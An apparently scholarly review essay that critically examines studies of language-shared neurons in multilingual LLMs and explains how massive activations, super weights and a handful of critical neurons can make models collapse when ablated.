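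In the edited-facts task, the model reads an invented fact in English and answers a question about it in another language. Removing the all-shared neurons, 8.7% of the total, lowered the German score from 55.1% to 4.9% and the Russian score from 30.6% to 1.9%. But removing a random 5% of neurons as a control lowered the Russian score even further, to 0.8%, and removing a random 25% lowered it to 1.1%. If losing neurons caused this drop, removing five times as many should have done more damage, so these runs may have differed in some other way. The Russian results therefore can't show that the all-shared neurons matter more than random ones.

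### How stable is the shared set?

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that almost no neuron keeps its class across all the examples of a task. So the removed 9.85% can't be one fixed part of the model that is all-shared for every question. The set presumably changed from one question to the next. "All-shared" would then describe how a neuron responds to a particular question, and the experiment would be quite different from removing a region of the model.

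This finding is less damaging to the idea of a core than it sounds, because requiring a neuron to keep the same class across all examples is severe. The demonstration uses 348 questions about capital cities. If a neuron had a 99% chance of being all-shared on each question, independently of the others, it would have only a 3% chance of being all-shared on every one. A group of neurons could therefore be shared nearly all the time and still fail the test. It would be more useful to know how often each neuron is all-shared.

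The size of the set also depends on the task. XNLI and the fact-editing task involve many more all-shared neurons than the questions about capitals do. The paper attributes this to the nature of the tasks, but the reason may be how the prompts end, because the analysis covers only the last token. The XNLI prompt ends in a question mark and the fact-editing prompt in "Answer:", while the English prompt about capitals ends in "is". Punctuation varies much less between languages than the word for "is", and some languages would end the sentence differently. Some of the neurons counted as shared between languages may simply respond to the same punctuation.

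Sharing also does not follow how closely languages are related. In the upper layers, German shares about as many partial-shared neurons with Chinese as with French, and on XNLI it shares more with Russian than with French. If these neurons had a specifically linguistic function, German and French would probably share more of them, since the two languages have the same alphabet and much of the same grammar. The Fudan group's single-language regions did reflect such relationships, with Spanish close to Italian and Portuguese. Counting positive activations may be too crude a method to reveal them.

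### Sparing the overlap

Zhao and colleagues select neurons by the size of their effect. A neuron, in their broad sense of a row or column of any parameter matrix, has an importance for a document $c$ equal to the change in its layer's output when they zero it:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{i \setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_i$ is the input to layer $i$, $T_i$ is the intact layer and $T_{i \setminus N}$ is the layer without the neuron. A neuron is called "language-specific" if its importance exceeds a threshold for every document in a language. The name is confusing because a neuron can be specific to German, French and English at once. Removing such a set, about 0.13% of all neurons, lowered average summarization scores from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA-2, and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Removing the same number of neurons at random made no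 difference.

In Mistral, the neurons that belong to the sets of all six languages make up 0.02% of the total. They are an obvious candidate for a shared core, and an appendix tests whether they are one. The test uses MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school math problems with 250 problems per language. The researchers removed the neurons of each language in turn, except for those in the attention blocks of the middle layers. Then they repeated the removal but spared the overlapping neurons:

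| Neurons removed | English | Average of five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| The language's whole set | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| The set without its overlap with English | 45.8 | 20.2 |
| The set without the overlap of all six languages | 45.6 | 18.7 |

Sparing the neurons shared by all six languages recovers 0.4 points, or about 5 problems out of 1,250. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these neurons are not language-agnostic. They argue that if these neurons handled general comprehension and reasoning, a model that kept them should have kept its performance.

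This doesn't follow. Suppose the model needs one group of neurons to read German and another to do arithmetic. Without the German neurons, it can't understand a math problem written in German, so it will fail whether or not the arithmetic neurons are intact. Yet removing only the arithmetic neurons would also make it fail. Let $S$ be the overlap, $R$ the rest of a language's set and $D$ the damage from removing a set. The experiment compares $D(R \cup S)$ with $D(R)$, which measures how much $S$ still matters once $R$ is gone. A shared core would show up in $D(S)$, the damage from removing the overlap alone.

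The English column contains better evidence for the paper's conclusion. The German set and the other sets all include the overlapping neurons, so every removal in the second row took them out too. The English math score stayed at 46.2%. If the model could do English math without these neurons and many others, it can hardly have depended on them for reasoning. Removing some neurons could in principle offset the loss from removing others, but there is no sign of that here.

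The overlap test left neurons in the middle layers' attention in place, but another experiment in the paper removed those neurons from Vicuna and tested it on common-sense questions. English accuracy fell from 57.8% to 33.7% on average, a larger drop than in the other languages. Removing the neurons found with Spanish text lowered accuracy the most, from 57.8% to 20.4% in English and from 44.3% to 25.0% in Spanish. So some of the "Spanish" neurons are at least as important for English. Zhao and colleagues propose that the model reasons in English in its middle layers, whatever the language of the question. Another possible explanation is a shared component that favors no language, which the overlap test can't rule out because it didn't remove these neurons.

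### Important for every sentence in six languages

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used almost the same method and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They feed the model 1,000 sentences of web text in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. A neuron belongs to the set $N_\ell$ of language $\ell$ if removing it changes the output by at least a threshold $\sigma$ for every sentence $x$ in that language:

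$$\lVert \mathrm{LLM}(x) - \mathrm{LLM}_{\ominus N}(x) \rVert_2 \ge \sigma$$

They then split each set into a shared and an exclusive part:

$$N_{\text{shared}} = \bigcap_{\ell} N_\ell, \qquad N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} = N_\ell \setminus N_{\text{shared}}$$

A shared neuron has to pass the threshold all 6,000 times. The "exclusive" category is much looser than its name suggests, since it covers every neuron in $N_\ell$ that isn't shared by all six languages. A neuron that passes for every language except Swahili counts as exclusive to each of English, Chinese, Thai, French and German.

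To save time, Chen and colleagues measure only the change in the output of the neuron's own layer. For a feed-forward neuron $k$, their formula reduces to

$$\Big(\sum_t A_{k,t}^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert v_k \rVert$$

where $A_{k,t}$ is the activation at token $t$. This is the size of the neuron's activations over the whole sentence, multiplied by the length of its output vector. It resembles the contribution score of Wang and colleagues, but they don't use that score to decide which neurons are shared. They use only the sign of the activation.

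The two definitions can classify the same neuron in opposite ways. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 at the last token in all ten translations is all-shared by the first definition, but its effect on the layer is probably far too small for the second. Another neuron in a LLaMA model might receive −1 from the gate-projection and 50 from the up-projection. The non-linear function turns −1 into −0.27, so the activation is about −13. If this happened in every language, Wang and colleagues would call the neuron "non-activated", but Chen and colleagues would very likely call it shared. Only Chen and colleagues' set can include rows and columns of the attention matrices.

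Because of the sum over tokens, one very large activation is also enough to put a whole sentence over the threshold. A neuron that takes a huge value at the first token of any text and is inactive afterwards would pass for all 6,000 sentences. It would be classified as language-shared even though it never responded to any difference between sentences.

### The shared-neuron ratio

Chen and colleagues applied this method to 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. In a typical model, the shared set and the exclusive set of each language are of similar size, about 0.3% of all neurons each. To follow changes between models, the authors divide the number of shared neurons by the average number of exclusive ones:

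$$\text{Shared Neuron Ratio} = \frac{|N_{\text{shared}}|}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell} |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{L}|$ is the number of languages. The ratio rises from one generation to the next. Among models of about seven billion parameters, for example, it is higher in Qwen2 than in Qwen1.5 and higher again in Qwen2.5. It also rises with performance on two multilingual benchmarks, MGSM and the exam questions of MMMLU. Within groups of similar size from the same series, the correlation with multilingual ability averages 0.92.

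That figure is limited evidence because the groups are tiny. The list of models contains three generations of Qwen at 7 billion parameters and four of Llama at 7 or 8 billion. With only three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Agreement across several groups makes chance a less likely explanation. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, including the amount and quality of their training data, and almost anything that changed steadily with the release date would correlate with ability.

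Another problem is that the ratio depends heavily on the model's weakest language, because an intersection can't be larger than the smallest of the sets. For example, English, Chinese, Thai, French and German might each have 150 neurons in their sets, 100 of which are common to all five. If the model hardly knows Swahili and only 40 of those 100 pass the threshold for it, the shared set has 40 neurons and the ratio is 0.44. If the model then learns Swahili and the other 60 pass too, the shared set grows to 100, the exclusive sets shrink, and the ratio rises to 2.4, although nothing has changed in the other five languages.

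The average benchmark score would rise at the same time because it includes Swahili. This can fairly be called more sharing, since Swahili now relies on neurons that the other languages already used, but it isn't evidence that a new kind of neuron has emerged. The ratio would correlate with multilingual ability even if only the weakest language improved. Repeating the calculation without Swahili and Thai would show how much of the trend this explains.

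### The Language Agnostic Score

Sharing alone doesn't make a neuron language-agnostic in this framework. Chen and colleagues reserve that term for shared neurons that have come to serve abstract functions such as reasoning, and they infer the change from ablation. For each language, they compare how much perplexity rises per removed neuron in the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} / |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} / |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

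The Language Agnostic Score of a model is the logarithm of one plus the average of this ratio over the languages:

$$\text{Language Agnostic Score} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell} \mathrm{Imp}^{\ell}\Big)$$

In older models such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, removing the shared neurons does about as much damage as removing the exclusive ones (a score of around 1), and the authors regard the overlap between languages as superficial. In recent models such as Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often raises perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones.

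This might also reconcile the paper with the earlier work on Mistral and Vicuna, which are older models too. Perhaps the overlap was unimportant in 2023 and became important later. But the different tests could explain the disagreement just as easily. Zhao and colleagues tested math after sparing the overlap, Chen and colleagues tested perplexity after removing it, and neither group ran its test on the other's models.

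The score exaggerates differences because it uses perplexity, which grows exponentially with loss. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 10 in some language. Removing the shared neurons might raise it to 910, and removing an equal number of exclusive neurons might raise it to 19. The increases are 900 and 9, so the importance ratio is 100. If the ratio is 100 in all six languages, the score is 4.6 (with natural logarithms).

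The difference is much smaller when the damage is measured as loss. Raising perplexity from 10 to 910 adds $\ln 91$, or 4.5 nats per token, while raising it from 10 to 19 adds $\ln 1.9$, or 0.64 nats. By this measure, removing the shared neurons does about 7 times as much damage, rather than 100 times. If removing them added another 2.3 nats, perplexity would reach 9,100 and the importance ratio would rise tenfold to 1,010, while the ratio in nats would rise from 7 to about 11.

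The logarithm is meant to make the score less sensitive to scale, but it is applied after averaging, so a single language can still dominate. Suppose the shared and exclusive sets are equally important in five languages, but the shared set is 1,000 times as important in the sixth. The average ratio is 167.5 and the score is 5.1, which is higher than the 4.6 of a model whose shared neurons are 100 times as important in every language. A score meant to capture independence from any particular language shouldn't rank these two models in that order. Averaging the logarithms instead would largely fix this.

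Dividing the damage by the number of neurons makes sense if the damage is spread over the set. But if one neuron out of 1,000 causes the whole collapse, the average describes neither that neuron nor the other 999. A stricter threshold that halved the set but kept that neuron would double the damage per neuron. The experiment removes each set as a whole, so its results don't show whether the damage is spread out or comes from one neuron.

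The trend may still be real. An increase of several orders of magnitude in perplexity would still be a large difference in nats, and the recent models do seem to depend heavily on something in the shared set, though what it does remains an open question. Chen and colleagues reason that both sets of neurons passed the same threshold, so they should be equally important if their roles were alike. Because the two sets are not equally important, they conclude that the shared neurons must have taken on a more fundamental role.

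But the threshold sets only a minimum effect, and neurons that meet it in six languages probably exceed it by a wider margin than neurons that fail in at least one. Even if the two groups were equal on this measure, it captures only the effect on a single layer, and a small change there can grow or fade in later layers. So explaining the greater damage doesn't require a different kind of function, let alone abstract thought. The ablation experiments measure perplexity on web text, which can worsen even if reasoning is unaffected.

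### Training the shared neurons

The paper's other test trains the neurons instead of removing them. If the shared neurons of a highly language-agnostic model are already mature, further training should help them little, and the exclusive neurons should have more room to improve. The shared neurons should benefit most in a model with a moderate score, while training either set should help in a model with a low score.

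Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have low, medium and high scores. They trained only the selected neurons on general documents, 100,000 per language, and tested the models on MGSM in five languages. The 1B model's accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points from training the shared neurons and 4.2 from training the exclusive ones. The 3B model gained 5.7 points from the shared neurons and 3.6 from the exclusive ones. In the 8B model, training the exclusive neurons added 4.0 points. Training the shared neurons helped this model less in French, for example, where it added 1.2 points, compared with 5.6 for the exclusive neurons.

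Training random neurons gained 1.0 point in the 1B model and 0.7 in the 3B model, and lost 0.6 in the 8B model. So the selection finds neurons worth training, which is useful in practice whatever those neurons do. The pattern also matches the predictions, at least on the surface, but the prediction for the 1B model is hard to disprove because it allows either set to do better. The gain from the exclusive neurons is about four points in all three models, regardless of their scores, and only the gain from the shared neurons varies as the theory requires.

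The differences are also small for the amount of test data. With 250 problems in each of five languages, the gap between 3.1 and 4.2 points is about 14 problems out of 1,250. Even the 3B model's extra gain from training shared neurons is only 26 problems. Scores in individual languages vary a good deal. Training random neurons raised the 3B model's German score by 6.0 points, more than the average gain from training its shared neurons. Before this training, the 3B model scored 57.2% in German and the 8B model 54.4%, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability affects these scores.

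The 8B result raises another problem for the theory. Chen and colleagues describe MGSM as mainly a test of abstract thought, which the shared neurons supposedly handle in this model. Yet the clearest improvement came from the exclusive neurons. Chen and colleagues can answer that the model's abstract thought was already good enough and that its grasp of the individual languages was holding it back. This is plausible, but then better MGSM scores don't show that a set of neurons handles abstract thought. The gains on MMMLU were much smaller. They reached 1.7 points with the 8B model's exclusive neurons and were 0.5 or less with either set in the two smaller models.

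The three models differ in size as well as in score. Comparing models of the same size from successive generations would have better tested the claim that language-agnostic neurons emerge as models develop.

### Shared by some languages, or by all

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?*, divide neurons into three classes because a two-way division does not fit neurons that serve several languages but not all. They estimate how often each feed-forward neuron is active in each of ten languages and count the languages in which that frequency exceeds a threshold. A neuron is language-specific if the count is one, language-related if it is between two and nine, and general if it is ten.

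In a version of Mistral fine-tuned for math, a non-English language has on average 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related neurons, which it shares with some but not all of the other languages. Many of these related neurons would count as "exclusive" under the two-way scheme of Chen and colleagues. English has only 46 specific and 603 related neurons. The paper's suggested explanation is that most languages also use the English neurons, so the method classifies them as general.

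This approach builds on *Language-Specific Neurons*, which uses entropy to select neurons whose activity is concentrated in one or two languages. A neuron that is equally active in every language has the highest possible entropy, so the method excludes shared neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) instead classifies neurons by their function. One type moves the model's internal state toward the language of its answer.

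In one experiment, Zhang, Lai and colleagues first removed the specific and related neurons of English, which changed MGSM accuracy by no more than two points in any language. When they also removed the general neurons, which are frequently active in every language tested, accuracy fell in all ten languages, by 12 points in English and by up to 24 in Japanese. These losses are serious, but they are not a collapse. The intact model solves about 76% of the English problems, so the model could still solve well over half of them after the removal.

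This result comes from one family of math models, and a different threshold would select different neurons. Still, it shows that a neuron can apparently be shared by every language without being indispensable, a distinction the other experiments don't make. Zhang, Lai and colleagues choose general neurons by how often they are active, while Chen and colleagues choose shared neurons by how much they change a layer's output. Both sets are small and common to all the languages tested, but removing neurons degrades a recent model by orders of magnitude only when they were chosen for their effect on the output.

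## Units that a model needs for any input

Removing the neurons that most affect a model's output can ruin its performance in every language at once, but the reason for their strong effect may be simple. Some numbers inside a transformer are so large that they set the scale for the values around them, whatever the text. Researchers have studied these numbers since at least 2021, often because they make models hard to compress, and can now explain fairly precisely how removing one weight among billions can make a model fail.

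### Outlier dimensions

Transformers usually tolerate a lot of deletion, often as much as half of their parameters (Text Machine Lab, 2021). *BERT Busters*, a paper from the same research group (Kovaleva et al., 2021), describes an exception in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. BERT uses LayerNorm, which is like RMSNorm but also subtracts the vector's mean. LayerNorm ends by multiplying each dimension by a learned scaling factor and adding a learned bias, so setting both numbers to zero deletes that dimension for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues did this to a few outlier dimensions. They changed less than 0.0001% of the weights, but BERT became much worse at filling in words and at other tasks. Several related models were similarly fragile, as was GPT-2, which predicts the next token as LLaMA does.

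A year later, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found large values while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers, which allow only 256 levels. If one value in a vector is 60 and the rest are below 1, the levels have to be about 0.5 apart, which erases most of the differences among the small values. Dettmers and colleagues called a dimension an outlier feature if its activations exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens, so an outlier feature is large repeatedly throughout a text.

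Size alone doesn't show that a model depends on a dimension. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models with eight billion parameters. In LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, dimension 3848 is up to five times as large as the next largest at every position. Without it, the model repeats the same tokens regardless of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest dimensions are of similar size, and removing the largest lowers accuracy only slightly on a small set of math problems, possibly because the other four serve the same function.

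### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes massive activations, which are rarer than outlier features. Each is a single value in the residual stream, in one dimension at one token. The paper loosely defines it as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly a thousand or more times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, the paper reports at most four such values among about 40,000 in a short sentence.

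| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Two largest values (mean ± standard deviation) | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | The first token and the first period or line break | 2,557 ± 141 and −1,507 ± 83 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | The first token | −1,278 ± 15 and −788 ± 8 | 0.4 |

These values hardly change from one text to the next. Across 100 texts, the standard deviation is about 5.5% of the mean in the 7B model and about 1% in the 13B model. For an activation of median size, the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean.

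The values also emerge suddenly, from the second layer in the 7B model and from the fourth in the 13B model. In the 7B model, they stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the sudden decay of such values to a layer with negative eigenvalues, which means roughly that the layer writes the opposite of what it reads.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also used Dettmers' definition to identify outlier features, finding 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None of these was a dimension with massive activations. So "outlier dimension" can mean either a dimension with large activations at many tokens or one with enormous activations at one or two.

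### How a large number becomes a constant

In LLaMA-2-7B, the vector for the first token of a text has a value of 2,557 in one dimension and −1,507 in another, which give it a length of about 2,970. RMSNorm divides the vector by this length and multiplies it by 64, the square root of 4,096. Before the learned weights are applied, the two large values become 55 and −32, while a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The next attention block therefore receives almost the same vector whether the text began with "Summer" or "The". Sun, Chen and colleagues saw this in the model's third layer, where the normalized vector had two distinct non-zero elements.

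An attention block computes a key and a value from this vector, and both are then nearly constant too. When later tokens compare their queries with the available keys, most of the scores are negative, but the score for the first token's key is slightly positive. Attention shares are proportional to the exponential of the score, which makes this difference larger than it looks. Suppose a token can attend to 100 ordinary tokens with a score of −5 each and to the first token with a score of 1. The first token receives

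$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 100\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.80$$

or 80% of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Since its value vector hardly depends on the text, the block adds nearly the same vector to every later token. Such an addition is a bias, a fixed term that a layer adds whatever its input.

Setting the massive activations to zero makes the first token an ordinary token. If its score is then −5 like the others, the 100 ordinary tokens together receive 99% of the attention instead of 20%, so each token takes in about five times as much from the others as before. The same thing happens in many attention heads across nearly all the later layers, and it would happen in Arabic as much as in English.

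Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model needs the massive activations or only the bias. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and gave each attention head an extra key and value that were learned directly rather than computed from a token. This model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. The comparison covers only one small architecture, but it suggests that massive activations compensate for something missing in the transformer's design.

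### Zero and mean

The same researchers changed the massive activations of the two LLaMA-2 models in a single layer, the one where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual:

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
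| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracy is an average over five multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 40%. The infinite perplexity may be partly due to the number format. A 16-bit number can't exceed about 65,500, so if the software computed perplexity in that format, any higher value would appear as infinity.

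Zeroing these values shows that the model needs them, but replacing them with their mean shows that they don't need to vary with the text, so they can hardly carry information about the text's language. Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did no harm, but this is a weak comparison because going from a value like 0.2 to zero is a very small change.

All three collections of test text were in English, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the same constants would serve Arabic. And a constant could in principle support some specifically linguistic computation later on. The results for images make this less likely. In CLIP's image model, zeroing the two largest massive activations significantly lowered accuracy at recognizing objects, while setting them to their mean made almost no difference. In another image model, DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations sit in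 an extra token that belongs to no part of the picture. Fixing all such tokens at their averages in every layer left accuracy at 87.0%. Pictures have no grammar, but these models developed the same kind of constant. (One of the three families of image models didn't, so not every transformer needs it.)

### The dimensions that the Fudan group found

In LLaMA-2-13B, the massive activations are in dimensions 2100 and 4743, the same two that did the most damage when the Fudan group re-initialized dimensions one at a time. The model has 5,120 dimensions, so the chance of a random pair matching is about 1 in 13 million. The two groups very likely found the same thing, though the Fudan group was looking for linguistic competence and the other for unusually large activations.

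The Fudan group names 1512 and 2533 as the outlier dimensions of the 7B model, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues report 1415 and 2533. Dimension 1512 may be one of the ten outlier features in that model, large at many tokens but never massive. The omission of 1415 matters more, because if the Fudan group spared only 1512 and 2533 in its test that protected the outliers, the removal could still have hit a dimension with massive activations.

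Sun, Chen and colleagues noticed the match at dimension 2100 and connected it with the normalization weight that ruins the 13B model. They describe the Fudan experiment as setting that weight to zero, but the Fudan group reset it to 1. The match doesn't fully explain this result either. The weight acts in the second layer and the massive activations appear only in the fourth, so the reset can't simply have exposed attention to them. It may have disturbed the early computation that produces them.

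### Super weights

Neuron $j$ adds $W_{ij} A_j$ to dimension $i$ of the residual stream, where $A_j$ is the neuron's activation and $W_{ij}$ is a single weight of the down-projection. If the neuron has an activation of 200 at the first token and the weight is 2, it contributes 400, while the other neurons together might contribute less than 1. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero would remove the massive activation from that dimension in every text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced activation spikes back to individual weights like this in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and called them super weights. Removing just one can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. In an example from Apple's summary, *The “Super Weight”*, the original Llama-7B completes a sentence sensibly but produces gibberish without its super weight.

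In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the neuron's high activity in Llama-3.2-1B to the feed-forward block's input vector. They fed the model five tokens picked at random from its vocabulary, a meaningless mixture of languages, and repeated this five times. In one example, the first token was the Czech word "stejně". Its normalized vector had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and below 2 in all the others, and the block turned it into massive activations. The next four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894, and the block produced no massive activations for them.

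The size of the output follows from the gated design of the block. Let $x$ be the value in dimension 894, and let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the weights that connect this dimension to neuron $j$ in the gate-projection and the up-projection. When $x$ is large, the other dimensions hardly matter, so the two projections produce about $g_j x$ and $u_j x$. The non-linear function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. For a positive $x$, therefore,

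$$A_j \approx \begin{cases} g_j u_j\, x^2 & \text{if } g_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Doubling $x$ quadruples the activation. In most dimensions, the effect would spread over many neurons. For dimension 894, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of it (measured by squared coefficients), so the output is practically a multiple of that neuron's output vector. A few entries in this vector are far larger than the rest, and they become massive activations in the residual stream. In an earlier explanation, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* treated the non-linear function as having almost no effect on these tokens. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of the six models they examined.

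They also fed vectors of random numbers into the block instead of using tokens. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest number into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. So a large number in the right dimension can trigger the mechanism without any tokens. They confirmed that such a dimension exists in models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

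### A replication with ten models

In July 2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, by three researchers at Amazon, tested super weights more widely. It first checked whether the same weights matter for different texts. Nine weights in OLMo-1B, an open research model, produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 English passages tested. The next most consistent weight did so in only 63% of them.

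The researchers then zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

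ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, mostly with four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. OLMo-7B has a perplexity above 40,000, a collapse as bad as OLMo-1B's, yet it still answers 60.5% of the questions correctly. It chooses the answer it gives the lowest perplexity, so it must still be able to compare English sentences and find the more plausible one. Much of its knowledge of English and of science has evidently survived.

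The researchers had no list of super weights for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. The largest weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing it makes no difference. For its removal to matter, a large weight must also multiply a large activation.

The researchers also conclude that the damage from pruning super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs". They can't establish this from their data, because they changed the models and the selection method together. (They also write that they chose the OLMo weights by size, which contradicts their table of results.) The five unharmed models include Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the collapsed Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.2-1B, in which Mao and colleagues found the complete mechanism for massive activations. These models probably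 have critical weights that a ranking by size misses.

### Weight times gradient

The Fudan group ranked parameters by the product of weight and gradient, and so does another study from July 2026. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, define the score of a parameter as

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

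Its absolute value has the same form as the Fudan score, but Datta and colleagues computed it on samples from English-language tests of programming, math and common sense instead of multilingual text.

The score does identify parameters whose removal causes a collapse. Zeroing about 1,500 parameters of Llama-3.2-3B, or 0.00005% of the model, brought its results close to zero on most of the tests. The smallest share removed in the Fudan group's main experiment was 1%, which is 20,000 times as large. So a tiny part of the core region could well have caused the collapse by itself, although Datta and colleagues didn't test LLaMA-2 or measure the effect on other languages.

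Choosing the same number of parameters by weight alone or by gradient alone did far less damage. The result for weights agrees with the failed search for super weights by size. A damaged Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly instead of solving a math problem about him. Another version of the model wrote fluently but divided the money among three people instead of four.

To first order, zeroing a parameter changes the loss by its WAG score, so zeroing the parameters with the most negative scores should improve the model. When Datta and colleagues tried this, the model collapsed, just as it did when they zeroed the parameters with the highest scores. The score finds sensitive parameters but doesn't reliably predict whether zeroing them will raise or lower the loss.

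Most of the selected parameters were in the last layers, whereas massive activations originate near the beginning, so very few changes can apparently ruin a model in more than one way. The last layers feed almost directly into the scores for the next token, so few layers remain that could correct damage there.

### Three to 45 critical neurons

Qin and colleagues searched for the smallest set of neurons that a model can't do without. They add strong random noise to the input 100 times and measure how much each neuron's activation changes on average. Then they mask neurons in order of this score, one more at a time, until perplexity on a 30-token passage has risen at least tenfold. They applied the method to 21 models from five families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. In 12 of them, five neurons or fewer were enough. These are ten of the results:

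| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | $6.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.6 | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
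| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The bottom rows show a different kind of damage from the top ones. With 45 neurons masked, Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity of 101, which is very bad but still far better than guessing. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold increase in perplexity, masking a thousand neurons in this model was not enough. Masking a handful of neurons can destroy most of the 21 models, but not all of them.

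The best evidence that the neurons work together comes from two small models with four critical neurons each. Qin and colleagues masked every combination of these neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any one neuron raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity was at most 30.2 with three neurons masked and 387,000 with all four masked.

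Qin and colleagues explain this as a tightly coupled circuit whose members can compensate for one another. Normalization could produce the same pattern without any circuit. Suppose a vector has 2,048 dimensions, four with the value 400 and the rest with 0.5. RMSNorm shrinks the small values to 0.028. If we remove three of the large values, the small ones become 0.056, which later layers can probably tolerate, so each large value is dispensable as long as another remains. If we remove the fourth as well, the small values rise to 1.0, about eighteen times as large.

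The example assumes that the critical neurons are where a model writes its massive activations, which nobody seems to have checked directly. Their location is consistent with this assumption, since most of them are in the down-projections of the first and last layers, and massive activations arise in the early layers and disappear in the last few. Qin and colleagues suggest a possible connection with attention sinks.

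One of their comparisons seems to count against this explanation. When they ranked neurons in three large models by activation instead of sensitivity to noise, masking up to 1,000 of them raised perplexity only modestly. Massive activations should have been near the top of that ranking. But if the ranking used signed values, a massive activation of −1,278 would be at the bottom, and the search would miss it. Missing one neuron is enough for the search to fail if any one remaining neuron can prevent the collapse.

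### Five languages, and zero on every test

Qin and colleagues repeated their search in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with 16 short passages, eight in English and two each in French, German, Chinese and Spanish. They report finding the same three neurons every time, though their table gives only the number of neurons for each passage. Because the search stops only when perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold, the result also implies serious damage on all eight non-English passages. But it comes from a single model, and the larger perplexity tests used only English text. The neurons also stay the same through later training. Masking the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity above 20 million in the two earlier 70B Llama models.

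We would expect to find the same neurons from French and Chinese text whether those neurons form a language-independent core or the search is responding to a mechanism that five random tokens can trigger.

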